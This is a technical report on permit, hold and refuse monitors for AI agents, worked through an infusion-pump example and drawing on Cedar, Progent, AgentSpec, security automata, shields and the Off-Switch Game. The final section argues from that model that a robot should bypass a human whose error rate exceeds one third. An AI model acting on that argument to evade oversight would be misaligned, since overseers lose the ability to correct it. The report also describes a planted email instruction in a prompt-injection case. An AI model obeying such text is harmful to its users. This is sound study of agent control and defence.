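not unknown          = unknown
false and unknown    = false         true and unknown    = unknown
true or unknown      = true          false or unknown    = unknown
```

Under these rules, a condition is true or false only if every possible value of the missing entry would give the same result. A fail-closed engine permits a request only if some permit condition is true and every hold and refuse condition is false, not merely unknown. A missing entry therefore cannot cause a permit, because the engine permits the request only if it would do so for every possible value of that entry.

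Fail-closed evaluation can still permit some requests when a fact is unknown. With the laboratory system down, a request for 12 mL/h still goes through, because "12 is above 25" is false and "false and unknown" is false. At 30 mL/h, R3 is unknown and the engine can't permit the request. A refusal may harm a patient who needs the drug, so a hold is usually better. The nurse's confirmation of the rate should not end the hold. Somebody has to enter the kidney status, and then the engine evaluates the request again.

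### Cedar's rule

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services that has only two decisions and a single combining algorithm:

```
Allow   if at least one permit rule is satisfied and no forbid rule is
Deny    otherwise
```

Cedar resolves the difficulty with the default by treating the two kinds of rule separately. A request that matches nothing gets a Deny. Adding a forbid rule can only tighten the decisions and adding a permit rule can only loosen them, so a reviewer knows from the first word of a new rule which way it can move them. The order of the rules makes no difference, which Disselkoen and colleagues also prove by machine. An exception to a forbid rule has to go into that rule's own condition, because no permit can outrank it. In Cedar, R1, R2 and R3 look like this:

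```
permit (principal, action == Action::"setRate", resource)
when { context.rate <= context.ordered };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"setRate", resource)
when { context.rate > 20 && !context.confirmed };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"setRate", resource)
when { context.rate > 25 && context.kidneysFailing };
```

Cedar handles errors less cautiously. According to its security documentation, the engine ignores any rule whose evaluation produces an error. Ignoring a permit rule can't allow anything extra. But if `kidneysFailing` is missing from the request, the last rule produces an error, so Cedar ignores it and returns Allow for a confirmed request for 30 mL/h. Cedar is therefore not fail-closed by the definition used here. One argument for this design is that if every error led to a Deny, one broken rule could block the whole ward.

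Cedar's documentation advises users to run a validator, which compares the rules with a declared list of attributes and reports any optional attribute that a rule uses without checking that it exists. The obvious repair satisfies the validator and still leaves the hole open:

```
no error, but still permits if the status is missing:
   context.rate > 25 && context has kidneysFailing && context.kidneysFailing

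fail-closed:
   context.rate > 25 && (!(context has kidneysFailing) || context.kidneysFailing)
```

In the first version, a missing status makes the condition false, so the forbid rule doesn't apply. The second version forbids the rate unless the record shows that the kidneys are not failing. The hospital could instead declare the attribute mandatory, but then something has to reject requests that don't conform to it, because the validator's guarantee doesn't cover them.

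### Getting a hold out of two values

Cedar's Deny covers both the request that a nurse could release and the one that nobody on the ward can. The hospital can recover the difference by running the engine a second time. An action is on hold if the engine refuses it as things stand and would permit it with a valid confirmation added. With E for the engine and c for the decision context:

```
permit   if E(c) = Allow
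hold     if E(c) = Deny   and   E(c + confirmation) = Allow
refuse   if E(c) = Deny   and   E(c + confirmation) = Deny
```

For a patient with healthy kidneys and an order for up to 35 mL/h, a request for 30 mL/h returns Deny in the first run because of R2. In the second run, `confirmed` is set to true, so R2 no longer applies and the result is Allow. The request is therefore put on hold. For the patient with failing kidneys, R3 forbids the rate in both runs, so the request is refused and the nurse isn't asked to confirm it, because confirming wouldn't change the result.

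Evaluating a request twice, first without confirmation and then with it, reproduces "most restrictive wins" with a default refuse if every hold rule is written as "forbid unless confirmed" and every refuse rule as a plain "forbid". Suppose at least one permit rule matches. If a refuse rule also matches, both runs return Deny, which means refuse. If a hold rule matches but no refuse rule does, the first run returns Deny and the second returns Allow, which means hold. If neither matches, the first run returns Allow, which means permit. In each case the result is the most restrictive matching decision in the order permit < hold < refuse. If no permit rule matches, both runs return Deny, so the default is refuse.

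The second run is hypothetical, so the monitor must never receive its Allow as a permit. The hypothetical confirmation must meet every requirement the policy sets for a real one, such as the right patient, the right rate and an approver with the power to confirm. If some requests need a nurse and others a pharmacist, the engine can make one extra run for each role, and the run that returns Allow shows whom to ask. The hospital must add another run to detect refusals that supplying a missing laboratory value would change to Allow.

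XACML has a similar mechanism for missing data. When a decision fails for lack of an attribute, the engine may list the attributes it needs, and the monitor may resend the request with those values added. OASIS forbids the engine to list an attribute that the original request already supplied, so the exchange has to end. A writer could build a hold this way by marking the nurse's confirmation as a required attribute, though only the name of the missing attribute would distinguish the hold from a failed look-up.

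### Progent: rules on the arguments of a tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of rule to AI agents. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, which requires it to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The policy allows Slack messages only if the recipient is `alice`. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows the tool `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

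Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither, which yields the same decisions as Cedar's rule. Each rule can also specify a fallback for blocked calls. Progent's closest equivalent to a hold is the fallback that asks the user what to do next.

An organization can place a general policy above the policy for the current task. The engine checks the task policy only if the general policy neither explicitly allows nor explicitly forbids the call. The task policy therefore can't allow anything that the general policy explicitly forbids, but it can allow a call that the general policy doesn't mention. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two together never allow a call that the general policy alone would block. This is not correct on their own definitions, because the general policy alone blocks every call it doesn't mention.

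An explicit permit in the upper layer is also final. If the hospital puts R1 in the upper layer and the kidney unit's R3 is in the lower one, the engine permits 30 mL/h without checking R3. Progent uses first match between layers, so a writer who wants lower layers to tighten decisions should put only prohibitions in the upper one.

A language model writes Progent's task policy from the user's request and proposes changes while the agent works. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval, even if the new policy also blocks just as many calls that the old one allowed. Otherwise, the change takes effect at once. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, 6% of updates needed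 approval, and the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

However, the test setup approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies and is not evidence for the solver check. The initial policy had already reduced the rate to 2.5% without any updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand. It also objects that hostile text in a tool's output could cause an update to relax the restrictions. The solver makes such a relaxation visible, but an approver still has to reject it.

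### Agentao and ElephantBroker: layers and levels

Agentao, whose decision function opened this report, makes its decision in a fixed sequence:

1. It refuses actions on a built-in list of unsafe ones.
2. In read-only mode, it refuses any tool that can change something.
3. It refuses anything that matches a prohibition for the current run.
4. It goes through the host application's rules and returns the outcome of the first match.
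5. It does the same with the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it holds the call if the tool requires confirmation and otherwise permits it.

The first three steps can only refuse, so a rule added there can only tighten the policy, which makes them the right place for a hard limit. The host's rules have all the weaknesses of first match. For example, if "permit within the doctor's order" precedes "hold above 20", a request for 30 mL/h that is within the order never reaches a nurse. The procedure rejects unknown tools, and Jin and colleagues call it conservative, but its last step permits by default any known tool without a confirmation flag. A tool can therefore be permitted because the person who registered it left out the flag. Third-party plug-ins can add checks before a call, but the listed powers of these checks only restrict, such as by turning a permit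 into a hold or a refusal.

Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, build the maximum into their system directly. ElephantBroker is open-source software that manages an agent's memory and checks its actions. It first sorts each action into one of ten domains, such as finance or code changes, and the operator assigns each domain a level of oversight. At the lowest level the agent acts freely, at the next the system logs the action for review, at the third a person must approve first, and at the highest the system blocks the action whatever anyone approves. The remaining checks produce a level of their own, and the stricter of the two applies:

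```
final = max(autonomy_floor, safety_result)
```

In their example, an agent tries to put new code into production. The checks find nothing wrong, but the operator has set production changes to "approve first", so the action waits until a technical lead approves it. During a code freeze, a fixed rule that no approval can override blocks the same action. These outcomes correspond to the pump's soft and hard limits, respectively.

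The formula prevents a check from lowering the level that the operator chose, but it can't correct a sorting mistake. If the software files a payment under changes to records, the payment gets the level for records. Taking a maximum also requires that all outcomes can be ranked by strictness. One of ElephantBroker's verdicts requires evidence from the agent and another requires a supervisor's approval, and neither is plainly stricter. The pump has the same problem if one rule requires confirmation from a nurse and another from a pharmacist. The maximum of two holds is a hold, but the engine should collect both confirmations instead of choosing one.

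ElephantBroker originally put its verdicts in the text that the language model reads and relied on the model to comply. Lupascu and Lupascu estimate that this works in about 95% of cases and call the gap unacceptable for actions such as payments and deletions, so they added a component that intercepts tool calls. ElephantBroker also applies stricter checks after it has let through three suspicious actions with warnings within five turns, so an action that passed earlier in the session may no longer pass.

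## Rules that depend on earlier events

Many ordinary permissions, like ElephantBroker's stricter checks, depend on what has already happened. A nurse must identify the patient before changing a rate, a pharmacy fills a prescription once, and a ward may give only a limited amount of a painkiller per shift. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds an authorization layer for AI agents largely from such conditions. Before the agent reads any outside text, the system turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, each with its prerequisites and a limit on the number of calls. An agent that must look up a report's recipient cannot send the report before the look-up, or send it again after reaching the limit. In tests with 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 400 from another benchmark, no attack succeeded, and utility under attack was 77% and 83% respectively. These figures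 are for the whole system, which also checks where each argument came from, so they don't show how much the history rules contributed.

### PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE

Past-time temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to earlier events. The events in the log are numbered from 1 to n, where n is the current event, and p and q are statements that are true or false at each event, such as "this event is a scan".

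```
PREVIOUS p    there is an event n − 1, and p was true at it
ONCE p        p was true at some event up to and including n
p SINCE q     q was true at some event i up to and including n,
              and p was true at every event after i, including n
```

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses these operators in rules for agents' tool calls, and can restrict each operator to a time window or to events involving one resource.

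The rule "only after identification" becomes ONCE scan. If the current request counts as event n, "at most once" becomes "not PREVIOUS (ONCE refill)", which covers only the events before the request. The simpler "not ONCE refill" would block even the first refill, because the request itself makes ONCE refill true.

The hospital now adds a rule that the pump agent may raise the rate only if a nurse has scanned the patient's wristband and nobody has reassigned the pump to another patient since then. In symbols, a raise requires (no reassignment) SINCE (scan).

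The definition of SINCE seems to require a search through the whole log for every request, but one stored bit is enough. The event that made q true is either the current event or an earlier one. If it is earlier, p must be true now, and the same event already made the formula true one step ago. Writing S(n) for the value of p SINCE q at event n gives this recurrence:

```
S(0) = false
S(n) = q(n)  or  (p(n) and S(n − 1))
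```

For the wristband rule, a scan sets the bit to 1, a reassignment sets it to 0, and any other event leaves it unchanged. The table shows a sequence of six events in which every requested rate is within the soft limit, so no other rule interferes.

| Event | Is it a scan? | Is it something other than a reassignment? | Stored bit afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0 | |
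| 1. scan | yes | yes | 1 | |
| 2. raise | no | yes | 1 | permit |
| 3. reassign | no | no | 0 | |
| 4. raise | no | yes | 0 | refuse |
| 5. scan | yes | yes | 1 | |
| 6. raise | no | yes | 1 | permit |

At event 4 the pump is connected to a patient whom nobody has identified. With ONCE scan instead, the rule would permit this raise, because the scan at event 1 still counts. With PREVIOUS scan, the rule would give the right decision at all six events, so a test with this trace would not reveal the mistake. Adding a second raise straight after event 6 would reveal it, because the event just before that raise is another raise, not a scan.

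### What the engine has to remember

Here the engine needs to store only one bit per rule for each pump. Each pump needs its own bit because a scan at bed 4 should not unlock the pump at bed 7. If a scan is valid for only 30 minutes, the engine stores the time of the latest scan instead of a bit. It needs a counter to limit the number of doses and a running total to enforce a budget. If the budget covers a rolling 24-hour window, the engine also has to store the time and size of each recent dose so that it can subtract old doses from the total.

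A budget rule must specify when an action counts toward the total. Suppose the ward allows 10 mL of extra doses per shift and the patient has had 8 mL. The agent sends two requests for 2 mL almost simultaneously. If the engine increases the total only when the pump reports a delivered dose, both requests pass and the patient gets 12 mL. The engine should therefore add the dose when it permits it, and subtract it only if the pump reports that it delivered nothing. By contrast, a prerequisite such as a scan should count only once the scanner reports success. Liao and colleagues apply the same principle to tasks, which advance to the next step only after the system has verified the actual result of a call.

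Missing events are dangerous when they make the engine permit an action it should refuse. If the log lacks a scan, the wristband rule fails closed: the agent gets a refusal and a nurse has to scan again. But if the log lacks a reassignment, because a porter moved the pump without entering it, the bit stays at 1 and the engine permits a raise for the wrong patient. If events are numbered, the engine can clear the bit whenever a number is missing, but this doesn't help when nobody made the entry. An expiry time on the scan at least limits how long the error lasts.

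A restart that resets the memory to 0 causes a similar problem for "at most once". There, 0 means that the agent has not yet used its permission, so the restart would allow a second refill. The engine must rebuild such a bit from the log before it decides anything. The wristband rule can safely restart at 0, since someone only has to scan again.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The monitor decides each request as it comes, but the hospital cares about whole runs, and there are requirements on runs that no monitor can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break the policy. He proves that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

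The proof depends on what the monitor can observe. It observes only one run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself. This excludes some privacy rules. For example, whether the pump's log reveals a patient's diagnosis depends on what the log would have contained in other possible runs where the diagnosis was different. The monitor also can't observe future steps. If a partial run breaks the policy, the monitor must stop it even if a later step could repair the violation, because the program might end before that step. Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never stop the run. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

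Schneider describes the enforceable policies with security automata, machines that read the program's steps one at a time. His simplest example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state for "no file read" and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send stops the program. One two-valued variable stores the state, like the bit for the wristband rule. Basin (2012) also counts history-based access control among the safety properties.

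The pump's monitor refuses a single request and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's stops the program. Schneider argues that giving a monitor the option of notifying the program does not let it enforce more policies. He also shows that several automata can run side by side, with the program stopped as soon as any of them rejects a step. The hospital can therefore keep a small automaton for each history rule instead of one large automaton that would be hard to read.

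In principle, an automaton may need unlimited memory, for example to check that a variable always equals the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider expects real policies to need little memory. He is more concerned about whether the automaton's symbols match real actions. A rule about sending covers only the ways of sending that its writer identified, and others may be hidden deep inside the system. On the ward, "reassign" must cover reassignments made through the form on the nurse's screen, automatically by the admissions system, and by the porter.

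### Why "must eventually" defeats such a monitor

Suppose a doctor must eventually review every raise. A raise without a review has not yet broken the rule, because the doctor may still review it later. This remains true however long the wait, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the agent, and stopping it would not produce a review. In Schneider's version, a seller must serve every customer who has paid. His automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except serve after a payment, but the seller can satisfy it by doing nothing.

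Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. If the review is due within ten minutes, then after ten minutes it has either happened or not. But the monitor still can't enforce the rule, because, as Schneider points out, a limit in seconds runs out even if the monitor stops the program. So although his result shows that every property such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, some safety properties can't be enforced. A limit counted in the program's own steps is different, because stopping the program also stops the count.

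Some events, like the passage of time, are outside the monitor's control. The monitor can record that a porter has moved the pump, but it can't prevent the move. It can enforce "no raise after a reassignment" but not "no reassignment after a raise", although both are safety properties and are worded almost identically. When checking a history rule, it helps to ask which event would complete the violation and whether that event passes through the monitor.

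For the doctor's review, the hospital can use the enforceable rule "no further raise until a doctor has reviewed the last one", which again takes one bit of memory. People remain responsible for meeting the ten-minute deadline.

### Holding as suppressing and inserting

Monitors can change a run as well as stop it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of the stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only end the stream, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can end the stream or add actions. An edit automaton can both drop and add actions. The monitor must be sound, meaning that its output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy.

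A hold is an edit of this kind, because the monitor suppresses the action and inserts it later:

```
events as they arrive:         raise to 30,    nurse confirms
events that take effect:       nurse confirms, raise to 30
```

The arriving sequence breaks the rule that confirmation must come first, and the edited one obeys it.

Editing also extends what a monitor can enforce. Suppose every raise must be followed by an entry in the patient's chart. A run that ends after the raise breaks this rule, but a later entry would repair the run, so the rule is not a safety property. A truncation automaton must either block every raise or risk that the entry never comes. An edit automaton suppresses the raise, waits for the entry and then lets both through, much as a database makes a transaction's changes visible only when the transaction is complete.

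*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that this method works for a class of rules called renewal properties, in which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its partial runs are valid. (The rule must also accept the empty run, and a program must be able to decide whether any finite run is valid.) The class contains every safety property and some "must eventually" rules, such as one requiring any run that does something to eventually include an audit. The edit automaton enforces this rule by withholding all actions until the audit takes place. It doesn't need to cause the audit, since a run in which nothing takes effect needs none. This approach would not do what the hospital intended for the doctor's review, because it would keep every patient at the old rate until the doctor arrived.

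The method has a gap when obligations overlap. Imagine that on a busy ward a new raise always comes in before a doctor has reviewed the last one:

```
raise A, raise B, review A, raise C, review B, raise D, ...
```

Every raise gets its review, so the infinite run is valid, but after the first event at least one raise is always awaiting review. A monitor that releases actions only when nothing is outstanding would never release any. Ligatti and colleagues conclude that an edit automaton can't enforce the corresponding rule about opening and closing resources when there are two or more resources. This result assumes that the monitor must output the actions of a valid run in exactly their original order. If A, B and C are different pumps and the order between pumps doesn't matter, the monitor can release each raise together with its own review. Their more general definition allows this reordering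 if the designer declares the two orders equivalent.

The larger difficulty for AI agents is that the 2005 construction lets the program continue as if a suppressed action had gone through. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible when the action needs an outside system, as when a program sends an email and waits for the reply. It is also impossible when the action would have a different effect later. Both limits apply to a pump. An agent that believes the rate is already 30 will look for the drug's effect in the next blood-pressure reading, and a rate that suited the patient at two o'clock may be wrong at three. The monitor should therefore tell the agent that its request is on hold, and should not automatically insert the action later. There are also actions a monitor can't insert. If raising the rate requires a nurse's digital signature, a monitor without her key can't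 produce it.

### Shields and replaced actions

Refusing an action is safe only if it is safe for the current situation to continue. An infusion pump can usually keep its old rate safely, but rejecting a command to accelerate won't stop a car that is already approaching a wall. Engineers of learning controllers and robots therefore use shields, which are monitors that replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

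A shield typically works from a model of the system. Before the system runs, a program computes the set of states from which some choice of actions can avoid harm indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do within the model. At run time, the shield allows any action that is certain to keep the system in this set and replaces any other action with one that does. For the car, the set excludes states in which the wall is ahead but too close for the brakes. The shield therefore intervenes while the car can still stop, whereas a monitor that only forbids "touching the wall" would act too late. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the car may already be unable to stop in time when the shield intervenes.

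The objection to shields is that they may substitute an action nobody asked for. Suppose the pump agent requests 60 mL/h, and the shield instead sets 20 mL/h, the nearest rate it can set without a nurse. If the doctor had ordered 6.0 mL/h and the agent lost the decimal point, the patient gets more than three times the intended rate, and every number in the log is within the limits. A refusal would have left the old rate in place and brought the mistake to someone's attention.

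Formal guarantees don't settle this. Transparency only requires a monitor to preserve runs that already obey the policy. When a run breaks the policy, soundness accepts any output the policy allows, so rates of 20, 5 and 0 are equally acceptable responses to a request for 60. Ligatti and colleagues discuss an even weaker standard, conservative enforcement, under which a monitor may ignore the program and always output the same sequence. Schneider remarks that replacing a forbidden step is "not materially different" from stopping, but he means that it doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce.

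Replacing an action is justified when there is no time to ask and people have agreed on the fallback in advance, as with emergency braking. Neither condition is usually met for a raised infusion rate, so a hold or a refusal is the better choice. If a shield does replace an action, the log should record both the requested and the substituted action, and the agent has to be told about the change. Otherwise it will plan its next step from the wrong infusion rate.

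### AgentSpec: triggers, predicates and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, combine stopping, holding and replacing in one rule language for AI agents, which they presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. A rule names an event that triggers it, the predicates to check, and what to do if all of them are true. The soft limit would look like this:

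```
rule @confirm_raise
trigger setRate
check
  rate_above_20
  !nurse_confirmed
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

A trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in the state of the world, or the end of the task. AgentSpec offers four kinds of enforcement:

| Enforcement | What happens | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| `stop` | the agent's task ends | truncation |
| `user_inspection` | the user lets the action proceed or ends the task | hold |
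| `invoke_action` | an action fixed in advance runs | shield |
| `llm_self_examine` | the language model learns of the violation and plans another action | refusal with feedback |

AgentSpec permits an action if no rule applies. When the model plans an action after examining itself, the formal definition doesn't require another check, although the accompanying text describes the checking as continuous.

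The predicates are ordinary program functions that receive the user's instruction and the run so far. They can depend on history, but the language has no past-time operators, so the programmer has to write the search through earlier events by hand, which is easy to get wrong. In one test, a language model wrote a rule against misplacing a lighted candle but left out the check that the robot had picked one up. In past-time logic, "the robot is holding the candle" can be written as (not put down) SINCE (picked up).

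For the code experiments, Wang and colleagues used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and wrote one rule for each category from its description. The agent tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, and the researchers let 58 of the flagged ones run after inspecting them and finding them harmless. Wang and colleagues claim in the abstract, and again in the conference version, that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases, but 333 out of 422 is 79%. The share rises to 333 out of 364, or 91%, if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. That figure still includes the 58 harmless programs.

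The household robots received instructions from ten hazardous categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, they carried out between 0% and 79% of the tasks, depending on the category. With AgentSpec, they carried out none. Success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and 96 of these were covered by a single rule that stops the robot from pouring onto anything not on a list of suitable objects.

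The vehicle tests used Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in eight scenarios in which it had broken traffic rules or got stuck. With AgentSpec, it complied in every run. The AgentSpec rules act much like a shield. One rule sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. However, an earlier project had developed the rules for these same scenarios, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well they would work in unfamiliar traffic.

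Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases it had not seen and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the robots, they report that 95.56% of the actions the rules blocked were hazardous (precision) and that the rules blocked 70.96% of all hazardous actions (recall). But the same 95.56% appears elsewhere as the share of risky cases the rules caught, which would make it the recall, so it is unclear how many hazards got through.

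Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. One code rule recognized only the sensitive files named in its examples and missed similar ones. A rule for the robots banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant, and one for the vehicles made them brake abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. An engineer reading these rules will notice a total ban on pouring more easily than a file missing from a list.

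Checking the predicates took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robots, whose tasks averaged 10 seconds. These times leave out how long a user needs to inspect an action, which on a ward would be by far the longest part.

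## Choosing which actions to permit, hold or refuse

Every hold takes up somebody's time, so the hospital can't send every request to a nurse. It has set its thresholds at 20 and 40 mL/h but still needs a reason for choosing them. It can use decision theory to find one if it can estimate how often requests are right and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Two thresholds from three costs

Let p be the probability that a request is right, meaning that a well-informed nurse would want the pump to carry it out. The hospital assigns a cost of 100 to permitting a wrong request and 10 to refusing a right one. Any hold costs 2, for the nurse's time and the delay. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose for now that the nurse always decides correctly. The expected costs are then:

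```
permit   100 × (1 − p)
refuse   10 × p
hold     2
```

Refusing has a lower expected loss than holding when 10p < 2, or p < 0.20. Permitting has a lower expected loss than holding when 100(1 − p) < 2, or p > 0.98. The engine should therefore refuse when p is below 0.20, hold when p is between 0.20 and 0.98, and permit when p is above 0.98. If the engine couldn't hold, it would switch from refusing to permitting at p ≈ 0.91, where 100(1 − p) = 10p. Holding helps most at that point because it reduces the expected loss from about 9 to 2.

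Yiyu Yao developed the general theory of such three-way decisions. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds as tolerance levels for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, derive them for cases where correct decisions bring a gain and a hold costs more for some requests than for others. With A for the cost of a wrong permit, R for a wrong refusal and H for a hold, the simple version is:

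```
refuse   if p < H/R
permit   if p > 1 − H/A
hold     in between
```

In their example, an oil company can drill at a field, leave it alone or pay for more seismic data. Every field has the same 35% chance of oil, but a probability alone doesn't determine a decision. Under the rule, the company should drill at one field, collect data at another and leave a third alone, because the fields differ in costs and revenues.

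The forerunner of this theory is Chow's rule for pattern recognition, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, a machine that reads printed letters, for example, gives no answer if no candidate letter is probable enough. Chow called this outcome "reject", but it corresponds to a hold, since somebody else then has to read the letter. With only two candidates, "right" and "wrong", the rule sets the lower threshold as far from 0 as the upper one is from 1. This is suitable when the two kinds of error are equally bad, which they are not for the pump.

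### An approver who misses some wrong requests

Nurses make mistakes. Suppose the nurse stops only a fraction q of the wrong requests, the pump carries out the wrong ones she misses, and she approves every right request. The expected cost of a hold is now:

```
hold     2 + 100 × (1 − p) × (1 − q)
```

Comparing this with the costs of permitting and refusing gives new thresholds:

| Share of wrong requests stopped (q) | Refuse below | Permit above |
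|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Holding is better than both permitting and refusing for some requests only if q is greater than H/R + H/A, which here is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. Below that value there is no hold band, and the engine should permit requests above 0.91 and refuse those below it, as it would without a nurse.

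If a nurse misses one wrong request in ten, the upper threshold hardly changes but the lower one triples. At p = 0.5, a hold has an expected loss of 2 with a faultless nurse and 7 with this one, while a refusal has an expected loss of 5. A hospital that learns its nurses are missing wrong requests should therefore mainly refuse more of the doubtful ones, rather than keep the same holds and ask the nurses to concentrate. A later section covers how often people catch dangerous requests in practice.

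The assumption that she approves every right request also matters. A nurse who rejects everything stops all wrong requests, so her q is 1, but holding a request for her is always worse by 2 than refusing it. A hospital that measures its approvers therefore needs to know both how often they stop wrong requests and how often they approve right ones.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies three-way decisions to robots controlled by language models and proves a similar result about when a robot should ask a question before acting. Asking is worthwhile only if the cost of the question plus the expected cost of mistakes after the answer is lower than the cost of deciding immediately. In the paper's cost table, a question normally costs 1 and carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20. A question about an unsafe instruction costs 2, because the person may insist. The extra 1 is the expected cost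 if the robot obeys such a person one time in 20.

Derner also replaces the single p with four probabilities, that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three types of bolt. Asking is the best response, even for a robot that is certain about everything else, because neither carrying out the instruction nor refusing it is correct. On the ward, "increase the rate a little" is ambiguous in the same way.

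### When an action can be undone

The penalty of 100 for a wrong permit is meant for permanent harm. If someone can undo the action, the penalty falls and the engine can permit more. With a faultless nurse and a penalty of 5 instead of 100, the upper threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.60. At 2.5 or less, the hold band disappears, and the engine should permit every action above 0.20 without asking anyone.

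But a reversible action still does its full damage if nobody notices it. Suppose staff notice and reverse 95% of wrong changes, with a loss of 1 each, and miss the other 5%, with a loss of 100 each. The average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, of which 5 comes from the unnoticed changes. Making reversal easier would hardly help, but a display that draws attention to every change might.

An action can also be reversible in one respect and not in another. A nurse can restore the pump's old rate in seconds, but she can't remove the drug already in the patient's blood. The harm from a wrong rate therefore depends on how fast the drug acts and how soon somebody checks. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by changing how the tool works. A mail program that waits 30 seconds before sending gives the user time to cancel, and a file system that moves deleted files to a trash folder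 lets the user recover them. Such changes are often better than asking for approval, because nobody has to review the many requests that are correct.

At the other extreme, suppose a wrong permit costs 1,000. With a faultless nurse, the lower threshold stays at 0.20 and the upper one rises to 0.998, so the engine holds some requests it would have permitted at a lower cost. With a nurse who stops 90% of wrong requests, the lower threshold also rises, from 0.60 to 0.93. As the cost grows further, both of this nurse's thresholds approach 1, and the engine should refuse nearly everything. A hard limit is justified in the same way when a mistake would be grave and permanent and the approver sometimes misses one, because a confirmation doesn't make such a request safe enough to permit.

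### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

So far the monitor has imposed the hold. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an agent has any reason to defer when it could avoid doing so. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

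Suppose the robot puts the chance that the action is worth 10 at 80% and the chance that it is worth −20 at 20%. A human who knows the true value and chooses correctly will stop the action only in the bad case. The expected values are:

```
act at once   0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
switch off    0
wait          0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0  = 8
```

Waiting yields 4 more than the next best choice, even though the robot is fairly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative and is positive whenever the robot considers both benefit and harm possible. The human's decision gives the robot information about U at no loss of utility. If the robot is already certain that the action is good, it learns nothing from the decision, and the gain is zero.

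If the human decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. An error rate of 10% reduces the gain from waiting from 4 to 2.8, and a rate of one third eliminates it. Above one third, a robot meant to serve the human's interests should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch.

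Their own model of error is kinder to the human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

```
gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C
```

S measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if overruling were unrelated to the action's value, as a power cut would be. Deferring is worthwhile if the robot is uncertain enough, and the human discerning enough, for the first term to outweigh the second.

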